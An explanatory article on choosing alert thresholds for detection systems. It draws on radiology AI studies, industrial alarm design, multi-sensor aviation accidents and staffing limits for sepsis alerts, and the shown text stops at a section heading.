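Delaying a system's alerts until people have searched for themselves may work better than changing the threshold. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. But they missed more of the cancers that the computer had correctly marked, 11% against 6% for people who saw the marks immediately.

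### A setting that made little difference

The newest direct test seems at first to favour a high threshold. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists read 375 chest X-rays with the same AI system at two settings, a month apart. Each time, they read the X-rays first without the AI and then with it. For opacities in the lung, such as nodules, the lenient setting marked anything that scored at least 0.10, and the strict setting required 0.35. With the strict setting, radiologists wrongly reported an opacity in 43% of the X-rays that had none, compared with 48% with the lenient setting. They found about the same share of real opacities with both. The researchers conclude that the strict setting reduced false alarms without a significant loss of hits.

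But even before they saw any marks, the radiologists had raised fewer false alarms in the strict-setting sessions. The table gives the number of X-rays with each result. For the radiologists' readings, this is the average across all six.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real opacities found by the AI alone, of 139 | 135 | 129 |
| Real opacities found by radiologists before seeing the marks | 123.3 | 122.2 |
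| Real opacities found by radiologists after seeing the marks | 127.8 | 126.7 |
| False alarms from the AI alone, of 236 | 144 | 107 |
| False alarms from radiologists before seeing the marks | 106.7 | 96.5 |
| False alarms from radiologists after seeing the marks | 112.7 | 100.7 |

Lenient and strict marks both added 4.5 hits per radiologist, but the lenient marks added 6 false alarms and the strict marks about 4. Most of the strict setting's apparent benefit therefore existed before the AI could influence the reading.

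At the lenient setting, the AI raised 37 more false alarms, but most of these did not change the radiologists' conclusions, and they did not slow the reading. The lenient setting still gave no advantage, although the rule of thumb would have favoured it, because the 6 extra opacities that the AI found led to no extra hits. The radiologists may have already seen them, or may not have believed the marks. Before lowering a threshold because false alarms do little harm, it is worth checking whether operators use the extra correct alerts.

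### Who can dismiss a false alarm at a glance?

Whether an alert is easy to refute depends on the person as well as the task. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's researchers by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judging whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. Each player first worked alone, then with one of three simulated assistants. All three assistants were right 75% of the time on videos in which half the vessels had stalled, but they made different errors.

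| Assistant | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Players' accuracy alone | Players' accuracy with the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 75% | 25% | 66% | 72% |
| Few false alarms | 55% | 5% | 66% | 72% |
| Few misses | 95% | 45% | 68% | 77% |

Across all players, the differences between the assistants could have been due to chance. The setting seemed to matter only for players of middling skill, who were right about 68% of the time without an assistant. Those who had the assistant with few misses improved from 70% to 80%, while those who had either of the other two improved by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The weakest players improved with every assistant, and the best players didn't improve with any of them.

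The likely reason is that most players were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. On their own, they correctly identified 75% of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalls. The assistant with few misses therefore helped them with stalls, and its mistakes were mostly about flowing vessels, which they could judge for themselves. Players followed about a third of its wrong recommendations, compared with about half of those from the assistant with few false alarms. They did this without understanding how the assistant was set. Only 5 of the 16 players who had the assistant with few misses and answered a question about its errors realised that it made more mistakes on flowing vessels.

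That result for middling players comes from only eight people. The comparison with the balanced assistant is also less fair than it looks, because equally accurate assistants can differ in how well they tell signal from noise. The formula for d′ gives 1.35 for the balanced assistant and 1.77 for the other two, so the balanced one was a weaker detector and differed in more than its threshold. The other two can be compared fairly with each other because their d′ is the same.

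The choice also depends on how many vessels have stalled. In the ordinary game, only about one in five has. If players kept the hit and false alarm rates they had in the experiment, their accuracy in the ordinary game would be about 79% with either of those two assistants. The one with few misses would still be preferable if missing a stall were worse than reporting a false one, but players would no longer be more accurate with it.

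Gadala and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task as well as the threshold. They asked 47 people to correct spelling in four passages with a simulated spell-checker, which highlighted suspect words but didn't suggest corrections. On an easy passage, the sensitive setting highlighted all 13 planted misspellings along with 9 correct words. The strict setting highlighted only 3 correct words but missed 6 misspellings, most of them confusions between words that sound alike, such as "there" and "their". Each setting therefore made 9 errors on an easy passage, and each made 12 on a difficult one.

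On the easy passages, the more skilled editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the less skilled editors did better with the strict one. The rule of thumb explains this, because a good speller sees at once that a highlighted word is correct, but a poor speller may change it to a misspelling.

The rule fits the difficult passages less well. Weaker editors should have found false alarms even harder to refute there, yet they did better with the sensitive setting, while abler editors did about equally well with both. The weaker editors may have done better because they would have missed so many of the harder misspellings on their own that the extra correct highlights helped them more than the extra false ones hurt them. The rule accounts only for the harm from a false alarm, but difficulty can also change the value of a hit.

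The size of these effects is open to some doubt because the researchers sorted people into abler and weaker editors by their errors on the same four passages. On the easy passages, scores varied more with the sensitive setting, so someone who happened to do well with that setting was especially likely to count as able, which could have produced part of the pattern. When ability was measured by a separate dictation test, which avoids this problem, the difference between abler and weaker people on easy passages was not statistically significant, but the combined effect of ability, difficulty and setting still was.

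Results from other tasks differ on which setting experts need. In the chest X-ray study, the three senior radiologists found significantly more opacities when the AI used the strict setting but not when it used the lenient one, whereas the three trainees improved with both. Tomiyama and colleagues suggest that the frequent marks may have led the senior radiologists to rely less on the AI. If so, the experts needed the stricter setting, the reverse of the spelling result on easy passages. The study had only three people per group, which is far too few to settle the question.

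### Novice and expert drivers

It is easy to argue convincingly for either answer. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a car collision warning with a sensitive setting and a strict one. One argument is that novices should have the sensitive setting because they often fail to notice danger, whereas experts notice most dangers unaided, so frequent false alarms would only tire them or lead them to ignore real ones. The opposite argument is that experts should have the sensitive setting because they can easily ignore a false alarm, while a novice might brake suddenly and cause a crash.

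Both arguments rely on effects that researchers have observed, so the choice depends on which effect is larger. Suppose that switching a group of novices to the sensitive setting prevents 2 collisions over some period and produces 100 more false alarms. If one false alarm in 100 makes a novice brake hard enough to cause a collision, the change also causes 1 collision. If the rate is one in 20, it causes 5. Designers can't tell from either argument which rate is closer to the truth, and their intuition is unlikely to be precise enough, so someone has to measure how novices respond to this particular warning.

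A measurement made in some conditions may not hold in others. Gadala and colleagues point out that rain makes it harder for experts to see hazards, so experts may need more warnings, while slippery roads make a novice's sudden braking more dangerous. The best settings for experts and novices could therefore reverse between summer and winter.

A trial is still needed because existing research on drivers has produced mixed results. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some simulator studies found that drivers complied less with warnings prone to false alarms, while others found little difference. One found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard. In the paper's own experiment with false alarms, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable, so neither setting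 would do much good for drivers like these.

Letting each person choose a setting would avoid the need to predict what suits them, but people may not know which setting helps them most. In the spell-checker study, the 35 participants who stated a preference were not significantly more likely to pick the setting with which they had made fewer errors. Better spellers were no more likely than others to pick that setting, and neither were people who had made far more errors with one setting than with the other. Similarly, face annotators who had worked with an AI preferred drawing boxes by hand in several respects after trying both methods, even though both AI-assisted groups had been faster and had found more faces than the group without AI.

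## How should settings allow for noisy sensors and signals that disagree?

People choose a threshold to suit readings of a certain quality, but that quality can change afterwards. Rain covers a camera lens, ice blocks a probe, or a sensor drifts as it ages. Many systems also have several sensors, which can give conflicting readings for the same case. Somebody has to decide how many readings to wait for, how to combine them, and what to tell the operator when they conflict.

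### The same threshold with noisier readings

If a worn sensor doubles the spread of the readings in the worked example without changing their averages, the scores of real and harmless cases overlap far more, and d′ falls from 2 to 1.

| | Caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean readings, best threshold (*x* = 1.45) | 14.2 | 72 | 188.5 |
| Noisy readings, same threshold | 12.2 | 230 | 386 |
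| Noisy readings, best threshold (*x* = 2.79) | 6.9 | 80 | 341 |

If nobody changes the threshold, false alarms triple and the system also catches fewer real cases. The cost rises almost to 400, which is what it would be with the system switched off. Raising the threshold to its new best value brings false alarms back to about 80, but the system catches only 7 of the 20 real cases. This removes less than a quarter of the cost added by the noise. Changing the threshold only trades misses against false alarms, so reducing both requires better evidence.

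The reset can also hide the problem. The system raised about 87 alerts per 1,000 cases before the sensor wore out, and about 87 again after the reset. A manager who watched only the number of alerts would think the system was back to normal, although it was catching half as many real cases as before.

Noise that comes and goes is harder to handle, because no single threshold on the reading suits both rain and sunshine. In the worked case, a reading of 1.45 means a 4.8% chance of a real case when the sensor is clean, but only about 2.5% when it is noisy. If the software can estimate how noisy its readings are, it can include that estimate in the score, and the 4.8% cutoff can stay the same in any weather.

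### Averaging, and what it can't remove

The simplest way to get better evidence from a noisy sensor is to read it more than once. Averaging *n* independent readings divides the spread of the noise by √*n*, so averaging four readings undoes a doubling of the spread. If all of the spread in the worked case came from noise that is independent between readings, averaging four would bring the cost back to 188.5.

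The spread probably wouldn't all be noise, though, because some harmless cases look suspicious however often anyone measures them. Suppose the original spread came from these lasting differences between cases, and only the extra spread came from the worn sensor. Four readings would then lower the cost to about 261, and even a thousand readings could not lower it below 188.5.

Averaging also adds delay. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, studied this delay in process plants, such as oil facilities, where a sensor may report every second and an alarm sounds when a reading crosses a limit. One simulated signal averaged 0 in normal operation and 3 during a fault. With a limit of 1.7, 39 raw readings exceeded the limit in normal operation and 263 failed to exceed it during the fault. When each reading was replaced by the average of the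 last eight, those numbers fell to 0 and 31, but the alarm came 6 seconds late.

The delay depends on the limit as well as the number of readings. Adnan also calculated the results with the limit near 1, where false and missed alarms are equally common. Averaging eight readings instead of two reduced both error rates from 7.9% to 0.3% and added only about 1.8 seconds to the average delay. The added delay is small because a large change moves the average over a low limit long before all eight readings were taken during the fault.

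### Several readings in a row

Many industrial plants use a *delay timer*, which sounds the alarm only after several readings in a row have crossed the limit. If noise alone pushes 10% of readings over the limit, and readings are independent of each other, the chance that three given readings are all over it is 1 in 1,000.

The wait depends on how strong the fault is. If a fault puts each reading over the limit with probability *s*, the average number of readings needed to get *n* in a row is

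(1 − *s*ⁿ) / [(1 − *s*) × *s*ⁿ]

For a strong fault, with *s* = 0.9, it takes about 7 readings on average to get five in a row above the limit. For a weak one, with *s* = 0.5, it takes 62, because every reading below the limit restarts the count. At one reading per second, a delay timer set for five seconds can therefore delay an alarm by about a minute.

Adnan applied the theory to flow measurements taken once a second at an oil-sands plant. The alarm needed the same number of consecutive readings to switch on as to switch off, and the limit made false and missed alarms equally common.

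| Readings in a row | False alarms and missed alarms, each | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.19% | 1.3 seconds |
| 3 | 0.64% | 2.8 seconds |
| 4 | 0.11% | 4.4 seconds |
| 5 | 0.02% | 6.4 seconds |

These error rates look too low, because the calculation assumes that each reading's noise is independent of the last. Adnan also tested some timers on the recorded flow measurements, at a slightly lower limit. If the readings had been independent, a timer that waited for five readings in a row past the limit should have given a false alarm about 0.01% of the time, but it gave one 1.2% of the time. This is probably because measurements of the same flow a second apart resemble each other, so one misleading reading tends to be followed by several more. Anyone setting a delay timer should test it on recorded data and not just multiply probabilities.

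Requiring three of the last five readings, instead of all five, makes the alarm less vulnerable to a single stray reading. On the recorded data, this reduced the delay from 6 seconds to 4 and missed alarms from 24% to 16%, while false alarms rose from 1.2% to 4.7%. (Missed alarms were common because these timers let the alarm switch off much more easily than the ones in the table.)

Another improvement is to wait for fewer readings when the evidence is stronger. Adnan describes rules that the Western Electric Company proposed in 1956 for spotting trouble in a process. The alarm goes off after one reading more than three standard deviations from the average, two out of three beyond two standard deviations, four out of five beyond one, or eight in a row on the same side of the average. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, chance alone satisfies each rule only about 1 to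 4 times in 1,000 on a given side. The rules therefore require roughly similar strength of evidence, but a big fault can trigger the alarm sooner.

Zang, Yang and Huang, in *Design and Analysis of Improved Alarm Delay-Timers*, add a similar exception to the ordinary timer. A reading so extreme that normal operation would almost never produce it sets off the alarm at once. This works well if the noise is usually mild, but badly if the sensor tends to fail by jumping to an absurd value, since each failure would then skip the check that was meant to catch it.

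### Separate levels for on and off

An alarm with a single limit switches on and off repeatedly when the reading hovers around that limit. Engineers call this chattering, and they can prevent much of it with a *deadband*, a gap between the level that switches the alarm on and a lower level that switches it off.

Suppose readings average 0 in normal operation and 2 during a fault, with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm switches on at 2. If it also switches off at 2, a continuing fault produces a new alarm about every 4 readings. If it switches off only below 0, the fault produces a new alarm about every 46 readings.

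A deadband doesn't delay the start of an alarm, because the upper level hasn't moved. In Adnan's calculations for one signal with a limit of 3, the average delay was between 2.2 and 2.3 readings, whether there was no gap or a gap of one to four units. A deadband does delay the end of an alarm. False alarms therefore last longer, and in the example above they take up about 4.4% of normal operation instead of 2.3%. This is usually a good tradeoff if an operator has to respond to each new alarm, but a poor one if the alarm stops a production line for as long as it lasts.

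### How long can the system wait?

The wait must still leave the operator enough time to respond. Waiting for five readings a second apart makes no practical difference for a tank that takes an hour to overflow, but on the road even a one-second delay matters, as in the Uber crash.

Designers should check how long a setting takes to detect the weakest fault that still matters. Adnan considered a pressure sensor, read once a minute, with three periods of faulty data. An alarm triggered by three readings in a row past a limit of 11.3 was an acceptable design for one of the larger faults, which it would detect after about 2 minutes, but it would take 17 minutes to detect the smallest fault. A trial that used only the larger fault would have missed this longer delay.

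### Combining sensors

A second or third sensor can improve the evidence without adding a delay. Suppose each sensor catches 90% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless ones, and the sensors make their mistakes independently. The system can alert when either of two sensors does, when both do, or when at least two of three do. The table compares these rules and gives the total cost of each for 1,000 cases, using the base rate and costs from the worked case.

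| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 90% | 5% | 89 |
| Either of two | 99% | 9.8% | 100 |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.25% | 78 |
| Two of three | 97% | 0.7% | 18 |

With two sensors, the choice of rule for combining their signals trades misses against false alarms, as a threshold does. A third sensor makes it possible to reduce both errors at once.

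The cost rule shows whether to use the "both" or the "either" rule with two sensors. Each sensor is 18 times as likely to alert in a real case as in a harmless one (90% against 5%), and about a tenth as likely to stay silent (10% against 95%). If only one sensor alerts, the combined likelihood ratio is 18 × 0.105, or about 1.9. This is below the 2.45 required for an alert in the worked case, so the system should stay silent, which is the "both" rule. If a miss were more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 20 times, the required ratio would be lower than 1.9 and the "either" rule would be better.

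The same multiplication works for sensors of different quality, where counting votes would be a mistake. It also gives a sensor that reports a full score more weight when the score is extreme, whereas a vote ignores how extreme the score is.

### When one cause fools every sensor

These figures depend on the sensors making independent mistakes. Suppose instead that something fools all three at once in 2% of harmless cases, while each sensor's overall false alarm rate stays at 5% and their misses remain independent. Testing the sensors one at a time would not reveal the change.

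| Rule | False alarm rate, independent errors | False alarm rate, shared cause | Total cost, shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 5% | 5% | 89 |
| Either of two | 9.8% | 7.9% | 81 |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 2.1% | 96 |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.3% | 33 |

Under "two of three", the false alarm rate more than triples, from 0.7% to 2.3%. Adding sensors of the same kind can't bring it below 2%, even if a hundred sensors all have to agree. The shared cause also switches the better two-sensor rule from "both" to "either", because requiring both sensors to agree still misses nearly a fifth of the real cases but now prevents far fewer false alarms.

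A weapons detector tested at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania seems to have had this kind of problem. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system, CurvePoint's Wi-AI, used small sensors near the entrances to measure how people and the objects they carried changed Wi-Fi signals. Software looked for patterns that suggested a concealed weapon, but it had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs.

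If a Wi-Fi sensor mistakes a metal bottle for a gun, taking more readings would probably not help much, since the bottle would affect each reading in much the same way. A second Wi-Fi sensor might well make the same mistake. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but if a bottle and a gun change the signal in similar ways, it would also let guns through. The most promising remedy is a different kind of sensor, one that makes mistakes on different objects.

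The school had hoped the system would reach 95% accuracy, when it could have become the main security check, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said it was "not near 95%". Even 95% would have been a poor target because so few students carry weapons. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of unarmed students, staff would have to deal with 50 false alarms for every 1,000 who came in.

CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency" and described Hempfield as a test site, not an operational deployment. That distinction is fair, and the trial served its purpose because the school found the problem before relying on the system. TechSpot gives no counts of hits or false alarms, so we can't tell whether any threshold would have been usable. The school still uses its OpenGate walk-through detectors, which the district is also adding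 to all five of its elementary schools, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026).

### When the system has no valid data

No rule for combining sensors can settle every conflict. When a conflict remains, the system can give the operator a single verdict, report that its sensors disagree, or report that it has no valid data. Three air accidents show how each option can go wrong.

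On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigator BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft's systems had detected the inconsistency, but no message on the crew's fault display clearly indicated it. The pilots learned of the problem from the autopilot's disconnection warning, which signalled that they had to fly the plane themselves but did not indicate the cause.

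The plane then climbed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Its stall warning was based on that angle, but the software treated the angle as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, according to ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*. An airliner in normal flight never goes that slowly, but in this stall the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped while the plane was still stalled. The captain, who had been resting, had returned to the cockpit just seconds earlier.

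The warning then became worse than silence because it discouraged the correct action. When the pilot lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall, the angle readings became valid again and the warning restarted. When he raised the nose, which was the wrong action, the warning stopped. The BEA found that he appeared to have reacted to the warning by raising the nose at least twice.

The software had three possible states (stalled, not stalled and unable to tell) but only two outputs, and it gave the same output for the last two. In the worked case, silence should raise the odds against a case being real from 49:1 to 156:1 if the machine is working, but leave them at 49:1 if it has no data. An operator who can't tell which kind of silence it is will be too confident that nothing is wrong. Over the Atlantic, the loss of data was itself a bad sign, because the stall had helped to cause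 it.

The BEA suggested that it might be better to keep the stall warning working even when the speed measurements fail. The difficulty is that a warning based on bad data may cry wolf. According to the BEA, turbulence at high altitude can set off brief stall warnings, and crews in earlier incidents had tended to regard them as false. A compromise would be to borrow the idea of separate levels for on and off. Once the warning has started, it would stop only when a valid reading shows that the angle is safe, and not merely because the readings have disappeared. (It would also need some way to switch off after landing.)

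Even a steadier warning might not have saved the plane. The crew had not responded properly to the earlier warnings, and the BEA thought that by the time the captain returned, it was probably too late to recover.

### When two sensors disagree

A Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle at which its wings meet the air. On 29 October 2018, one of them gave wrong readings on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. According to the Associated Press's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that MCAS, an automated system that could push the nose down, relied on only one of the two sensors.

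Boeing had considered one sensor adequate because of its assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the investigators said these assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. The pilots did not know that MCAS existed. As with Uber's test car, the design relied on operators to correct the machine but did not give them what they needed to do so.

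Comparing the two sensors would have shown that MCAS should not act on either, though identifying the faulty one would have taken a third sensor or other evidence. Code7700, a website for pilots, explains that older systems for pushing the nose down in a stall usually rely on two sensors. If these disagree, the system may alert the crew instead of pushing. This is the "both" rule, and it makes sense when acting wrongly is very dangerous and a pilot can take over the task. According to World of Aviation, Boeing said after the accident that MCAS would compare both sensors in future.

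The push and a warning message can follow different rules, like the chime and the brakes in Uber's car. The push should require both sensors to agree, while a message could appear when either one detects a stall.

The 737 MAX was also supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but this alert was not working. Boeing said the alert was not essential for flying the plane. Even if that is true, an alert that pilots can do little about in the air can still help mechanics find what to repair. Investigators noted that without this one the crew could not document the miscalibrated sensor, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

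But telling people about a disagreement may not change what they do, as in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. A message such as "sensors disagree" will probably help more if it also includes what has stopped working and what the operator should do. On the Air France flight, the crew noticed that they had lost their speed readings but did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

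### When there is no time to weigh the evidence

Sometimes the operator has only seconds to choose between conflicting signals and no information to help decide. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that coordinates between aircraft, instructing one crew to climb and the other to descend. The Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, but the air traffic controller, who could not see that instruction, told them to descend. They followed the controller while the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

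Showing the Russian crew both pieces of advice did not help, because they could not tell which was right in the time they had. Combining the advice to climb with the advice to descend would have been no better, since it would have kept the plane level. They needed a rule, settled in advance, about which source to obey. The German investigators found that the international rules and the manuals on this point were incomplete and partly contradictory.

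International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even when a controller says otherwise. Its advice to one crew is safe only if the other crew also follows theirs. A pilot who acts on individual judgment, however sensible, can steer into the path of someone who is obeying the system. The rule therefore applies even when the controller has better information than TCAS.

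## How should the number of alerts fit the staff who must answer them?

Unlike a pilot, who stops other tasks to obey a collision warning, a nurse or fraud analyst gets a stream of alerts on top of other work. Whoever sets the alert threshold therefore also decides how many hours of the day these staff spend answering alerts.

### From a threshold to hours of work

*Partial VOROS* (2025), a proposal for comparing classifiers when staff time is limited, gives the number of alerts as

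alerts = real cases × hit rate + harmless cases × false alarm rate

and rules out any threshold that produces more alerts than staff can handle. When the thing sought is rare, nearly all of the workload comes from the false alarm rate.

Suppose the system in the worked case screens 1,000 cases per shift, and each alert takes ten minutes to answer. The machine-alone threshold produces 87 alerts, or 14.5 hours of work, which would keep two people busy for almost a whole shift. The setting with a 95% hit rate produces 373 alerts, or 62 hours of work.

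Now suppose the staff have time for only 50 alerts and act on each one they answer. If the threshold stays where it is and they answer 50 of the 87 in no particular order, they find about 8 of the 20 real cases, at a total cost of 278. If somebody raises the threshold to *x* = 1.76, so that the system raises only 50 alerts, they find about 12 and the cost is 201. That is not much worse than the 188.5 they could achieve with time for all 87. (Staff who can see the scores and start from the top would do just as well without a new threshold.)

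This calculation also gives the value of extra staff time. At the stricter threshold, the next case just below it has an 8.6% chance of being real, so answering one more alert would reduce harm by about 0.8 units on average. If ten minutes of a nurse's time is worth less than that, the hospital should find more nurses.

If staff can answer 50 alerts per shift, an average of 50 is still too many, because the number varies from shift to shift. Even if alerts arrive independently, nearly half of shifts would bring more than 50. The average has to be around 40 to stay within 50 on about 95% of shifts.

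Alerts often arrive in clusters. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, which describes the episode, points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short.

### When people also act without an alert

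So far, only flagged cases have taken up staff time. In many services, people also ask for help unprompted, or staff offer it without an alert, and these cases compete with the flagged ones for the same places. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, describe such a service with three quantities. The *baseline* is the chance that somebody requests the service without an alert, the *lift* is how much an alert adds to that chance, and the *capacity* is the number of people the service can take. When there are more requests than places, the model fills the places at random, as a rough stand-in for first come, first served. On average, then:

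requests = people × (baseline + lift × share flagged)

benefit = (requests or capacity, whichever is smaller) × average need of those who ask

In their example, 100 people have needs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the algorithm ranks them perfectly by need. Each person has a 0.1 chance of asking unprompted and a 0.6 chance if flagged. The table applies the two formulas to several settings.

| Share flagged | Requests | Average need of those who ask | Benefit with 10 places | Benefit with 20 places | Benefit with 40 places |
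| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| 40% | 30 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| 60% | 40 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| Everybody | 60 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

With 40 places, it is best to flag 60% of people, which brings in exactly 40 requests. Flagging 40% would leave ten places empty.

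With 10 places, it is best to flag about 30% of people, even though unprompted requests would fill all ten places. Those requests come from people of average need. Flagging the neediest 30% prompts more of them to ask, so each place is more likely to go to one of them. Flagging many more than 30% undoes the gain, because the extra requests come from less needy people, most of whom would not otherwise have asked. Chan and colleagues call both problems *cannibalization*, because less valuable requests crowd out more valuable ones.

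The general rule compares two shares. The first is the share that just fills the service:

share that fills the service = (capacity / people − baseline) / lift

The second share maximizes the average need of those who ask. The service can find it by flagging more people as long as the next person's need is above the average among those already asking. In the example, this share is 29%. The service should flag the larger of the two shares, which means using the more lenient cutoff. With 40 places the two shares are 60% and 29%, and with 10 places they are 0% and 29%. The stricter cutoff would leave about 15 of the 40 places empty, and with 10 places it would alert nobody.

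If people request a service only when flagged, it should flag just enough people to fill its places. The same applies to a fraud analyst who sees only flagged payments. If the service can always take the neediest requester first, the model's best policy is to flag everybody, because extra requests can't displace anyone needier.

Here, flagging too few people loses more of the benefit than flagging too many. Flagging 40% instead of 60% loses 19% of the benefit when there are 40 places, while flagging 40% instead of 30% loses only about 1% when there are 10. However, the model doesn't include harm to the people the service turns away, or the burden on staff who read alerts they have no time to act on.

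It also assumes that the lift stays the same however many people the system flags. Suppose the service with 40 places flagged 60% of people, but they took the alerts less seriously because they were so common, and the lift fell from 0.5 to 0.3. The service would get 28 requests and a benefit of 17.6. It would do better to flag 40% and keep the lift at 0.5.

### A simulated sepsis ward

Chan and colleagues applied the model to records of 85,160 patient visits at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. In each simulated shift, a physician assistant covers 200 patients and has time to check 10 to 100 of them. Software flags the patients most likely to develop sepsis within eight hours, and the benefit is the number of true cases the assistant checks.

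Always flagging the top 20% or the top 40% of patients lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best threshold achieved. Making up a 40% loss would take about 67% more staff. When the assistant could check very few patients, the best setting was much stricter than either of these, flagging 8% of patients with one prediction model and less than 5% with another.

The less accurate of those two models found more cases when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients. The researchers had trained it themselves, and its area under the ROC curve was 0.806, compared with 0.826 for a commercial model from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records. Within that range of 10 to 30 patients, it found 13.1% more cases on average and 22.8% more at most. This can happen because the area under the curve gives equal weight to every threshold, including many that a short-staffed ward would never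 use. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) argues that a model trained for some other objective may rank cases poorly for a team that can handle only a few, so developers should build the limit into training instead of only moving the threshold afterwards.

These results come from a simulation that relies partly on educated guesses. A clinical collaborator estimated the baseline of 0.1 and the lift of 0.5. The simulation also assumes that sick and healthy unflagged patients are equally likely to be checked, whereas real clinicians presumably notice some of the sick ones. In an extension of the model, crowding out did less damage when the people who asked unprompted were needier than average.

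The main results also assume that the assistant picks at random among the patients due a check. Chan and colleagues tested this assumption by having the assistant check high-scoring patients first. Their threshold stayed close to the best one except when the assistant could check very few patients, and the two fixed settings still lost up to half of the benefit.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

Hospital staff use the term *alert fatigue* for when people stop responding to alerts because there are so many. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where clinicians had disengaged from an earlier tool because it raised so many false alarms. For the replacement, the developers chose a cutoff meant to avoid fatigue and accepted a hit rate of 76%, just short of their 80% goal.

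A well-known case of too many alerts is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised alerts for nearly 7,000 patients, only 12% of whom had sepsis. The researchers used a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At that threshold, 18% of hospitalized patients set off an alert, but only 7% of sepsis cases were ones that the model flagged and clinicians had missed.

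A different threshold would not have fixed this model's poor accuracy. Its hit rate of 33% and false alarm rate of about 17% give a d′ of only 0.5. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of sepsis cases would have meant flagging more than 60% of the patients without sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old one.

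The same threshold would catch different shares of sepsis cases at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. The workload at that catch rate also differed. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, Michigan would have about 50 newly flagged patients a day, about 7 of them with sepsis, while MetroHealth in Cleveland would have about 13, about 3 of them with sepsis. At ten minutes per patient, staff would need more than eight hours a day at Michigan and a little over two at MetroHealth.

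Even those figures understate the load if each patient can set off several alerts. The model computes a new score every 15 minutes, and a patient who stays above the threshold could trigger an alert each time. Wong and colleagues found that between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. But if every score above the threshold set off an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours before sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* also found that, at a threshold of 25, 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that plans its staffing from the per-patient figure could have far too few staff to answer the alerts.

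One remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for some time after the first. In Wong and colleagues' analysis, an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining alerts were still false.

### Kaiser Permanente's alerts

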